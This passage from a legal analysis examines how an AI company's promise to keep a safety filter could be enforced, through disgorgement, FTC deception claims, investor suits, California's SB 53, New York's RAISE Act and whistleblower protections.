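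Musk's claim for money also suggests a better remedy than damages, called disgorgement, which takes away the defendant's gains. Musk asked for the defendants' gains rather than the return of his $38 million, and his expert attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to his contributions. Courts can order disgorgement against someone who breaches a duty of loyalty, and according to the pretrial order, a company that knowingly helps can lose its own profits too. In the filter example, disgorgement would take the $2 billion the company gained, even though the safety body lost only $10 million, and it would not be a penalty. American courts rarely award it for an ordinary breach of contract but are more willing to when a trustee has been disloyal, which is another reason to put the veto in a purpose trust. If the example company bribed the trustees, an enforcer could try to recover everything the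 company made from the bribe.

### Deception claims and investor suits

Some laws let a public agency enforce a promise that a company made to no specific person. The FTC can sue a company whose statements mislead consumers about something that matters to them, as it did over Toysmart's privacy promise. Its remedies can also cover the company's technology. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage app that had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts but kept them. The settlement required the company to delete the face recognition models it had built from users' photos.

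The FTC is poorly placed to protect the example company's filter, though. It would have to show that the claim about the filter mattered to customers, and most of them don't care whether a model helps with coups. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that one of the agency's main powers to sue does not let it recover money for consumers, so a first offence often leads only to an order about future behaviour. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC's statute. And a company that announces it will drop the filter next month has not deceived anyone about what it will offer from then on, although customers who paid in advance for a filtered model might still have a complaint.

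Investors can sue over false statements too. People who bought shares in a public offering can recover losses caused by a materially misleading statement in the offering documents, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness. If the example company went public and its prospectus described the filter as working when engineers had already disabled it, people who bought the shares would have a claim.

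Investor suits are a poor way to enforce a promise to keep a safeguard, for two reasons. A statement that was true on the day of the offering does not become false because the board changes its mind a year later. Investors must also show a loss, and removing the filter would probably raise the share price until something went wrong. Massey Energy, an American coal company, had made reassuring claims about its safety record before an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 miners in 2010. Its investors later obtained a $265 million settlement. The threat of such a suit gives directors a reason to describe their safeguards accurately but little reason to keep them, and the money comes years after the disaster.

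### State laws on published frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring the largest AI developers to publish and follow their own framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

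A developer can still amend the framework before it removes a safeguard. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it needs no one's approval and does not have to announce the change in advance. The example company could therefore delete the filter from its framework on Monday and from its model on Tuesday without penalty, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons on time.

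The filter may not belong in the framework. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, through listed routes such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Planning the bloodless occupation of a parliament does not obviously fit that definition. The company could add the filter to its framework voluntarily, but a court might hold that the duty to comply covers only the risks the statute defines. The penalty is also small, since California would have to prove 2,000 violations to take away a gain of $2 billion.

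Only the attorney general can sue. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI disagreed about what the framework meant. The group could publish its accusation and send it to the state, but it could not ask a judge to decide who was right.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too leaves enforcement to the state, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns developers' published frameworks. How well it would protect the filter depends on the same points, above all whether a developer can rewrite its framework before departing from it.

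SB 53 may help private plaintiffs most by protecting their sources. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees who assess these risks and report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, and it lets those employees sue over retaliation. An engineer who knows that the filter has stopped working is probably the best witness a safety body could have, but the law does not clearly protect someone who tells a private charity. The company's contract should therefore let staff report failures of the Filter Test directly to the safety body.

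The example company could also combine the two kinds of enforcement. It would put the Filter Test in its published framework and promise the safety body, by contract, not to amend that part without the body's consent. The attorney general could then try to penalise a secret breach, and the safety body could ask Chancery to stop an open amendment before it took effect.
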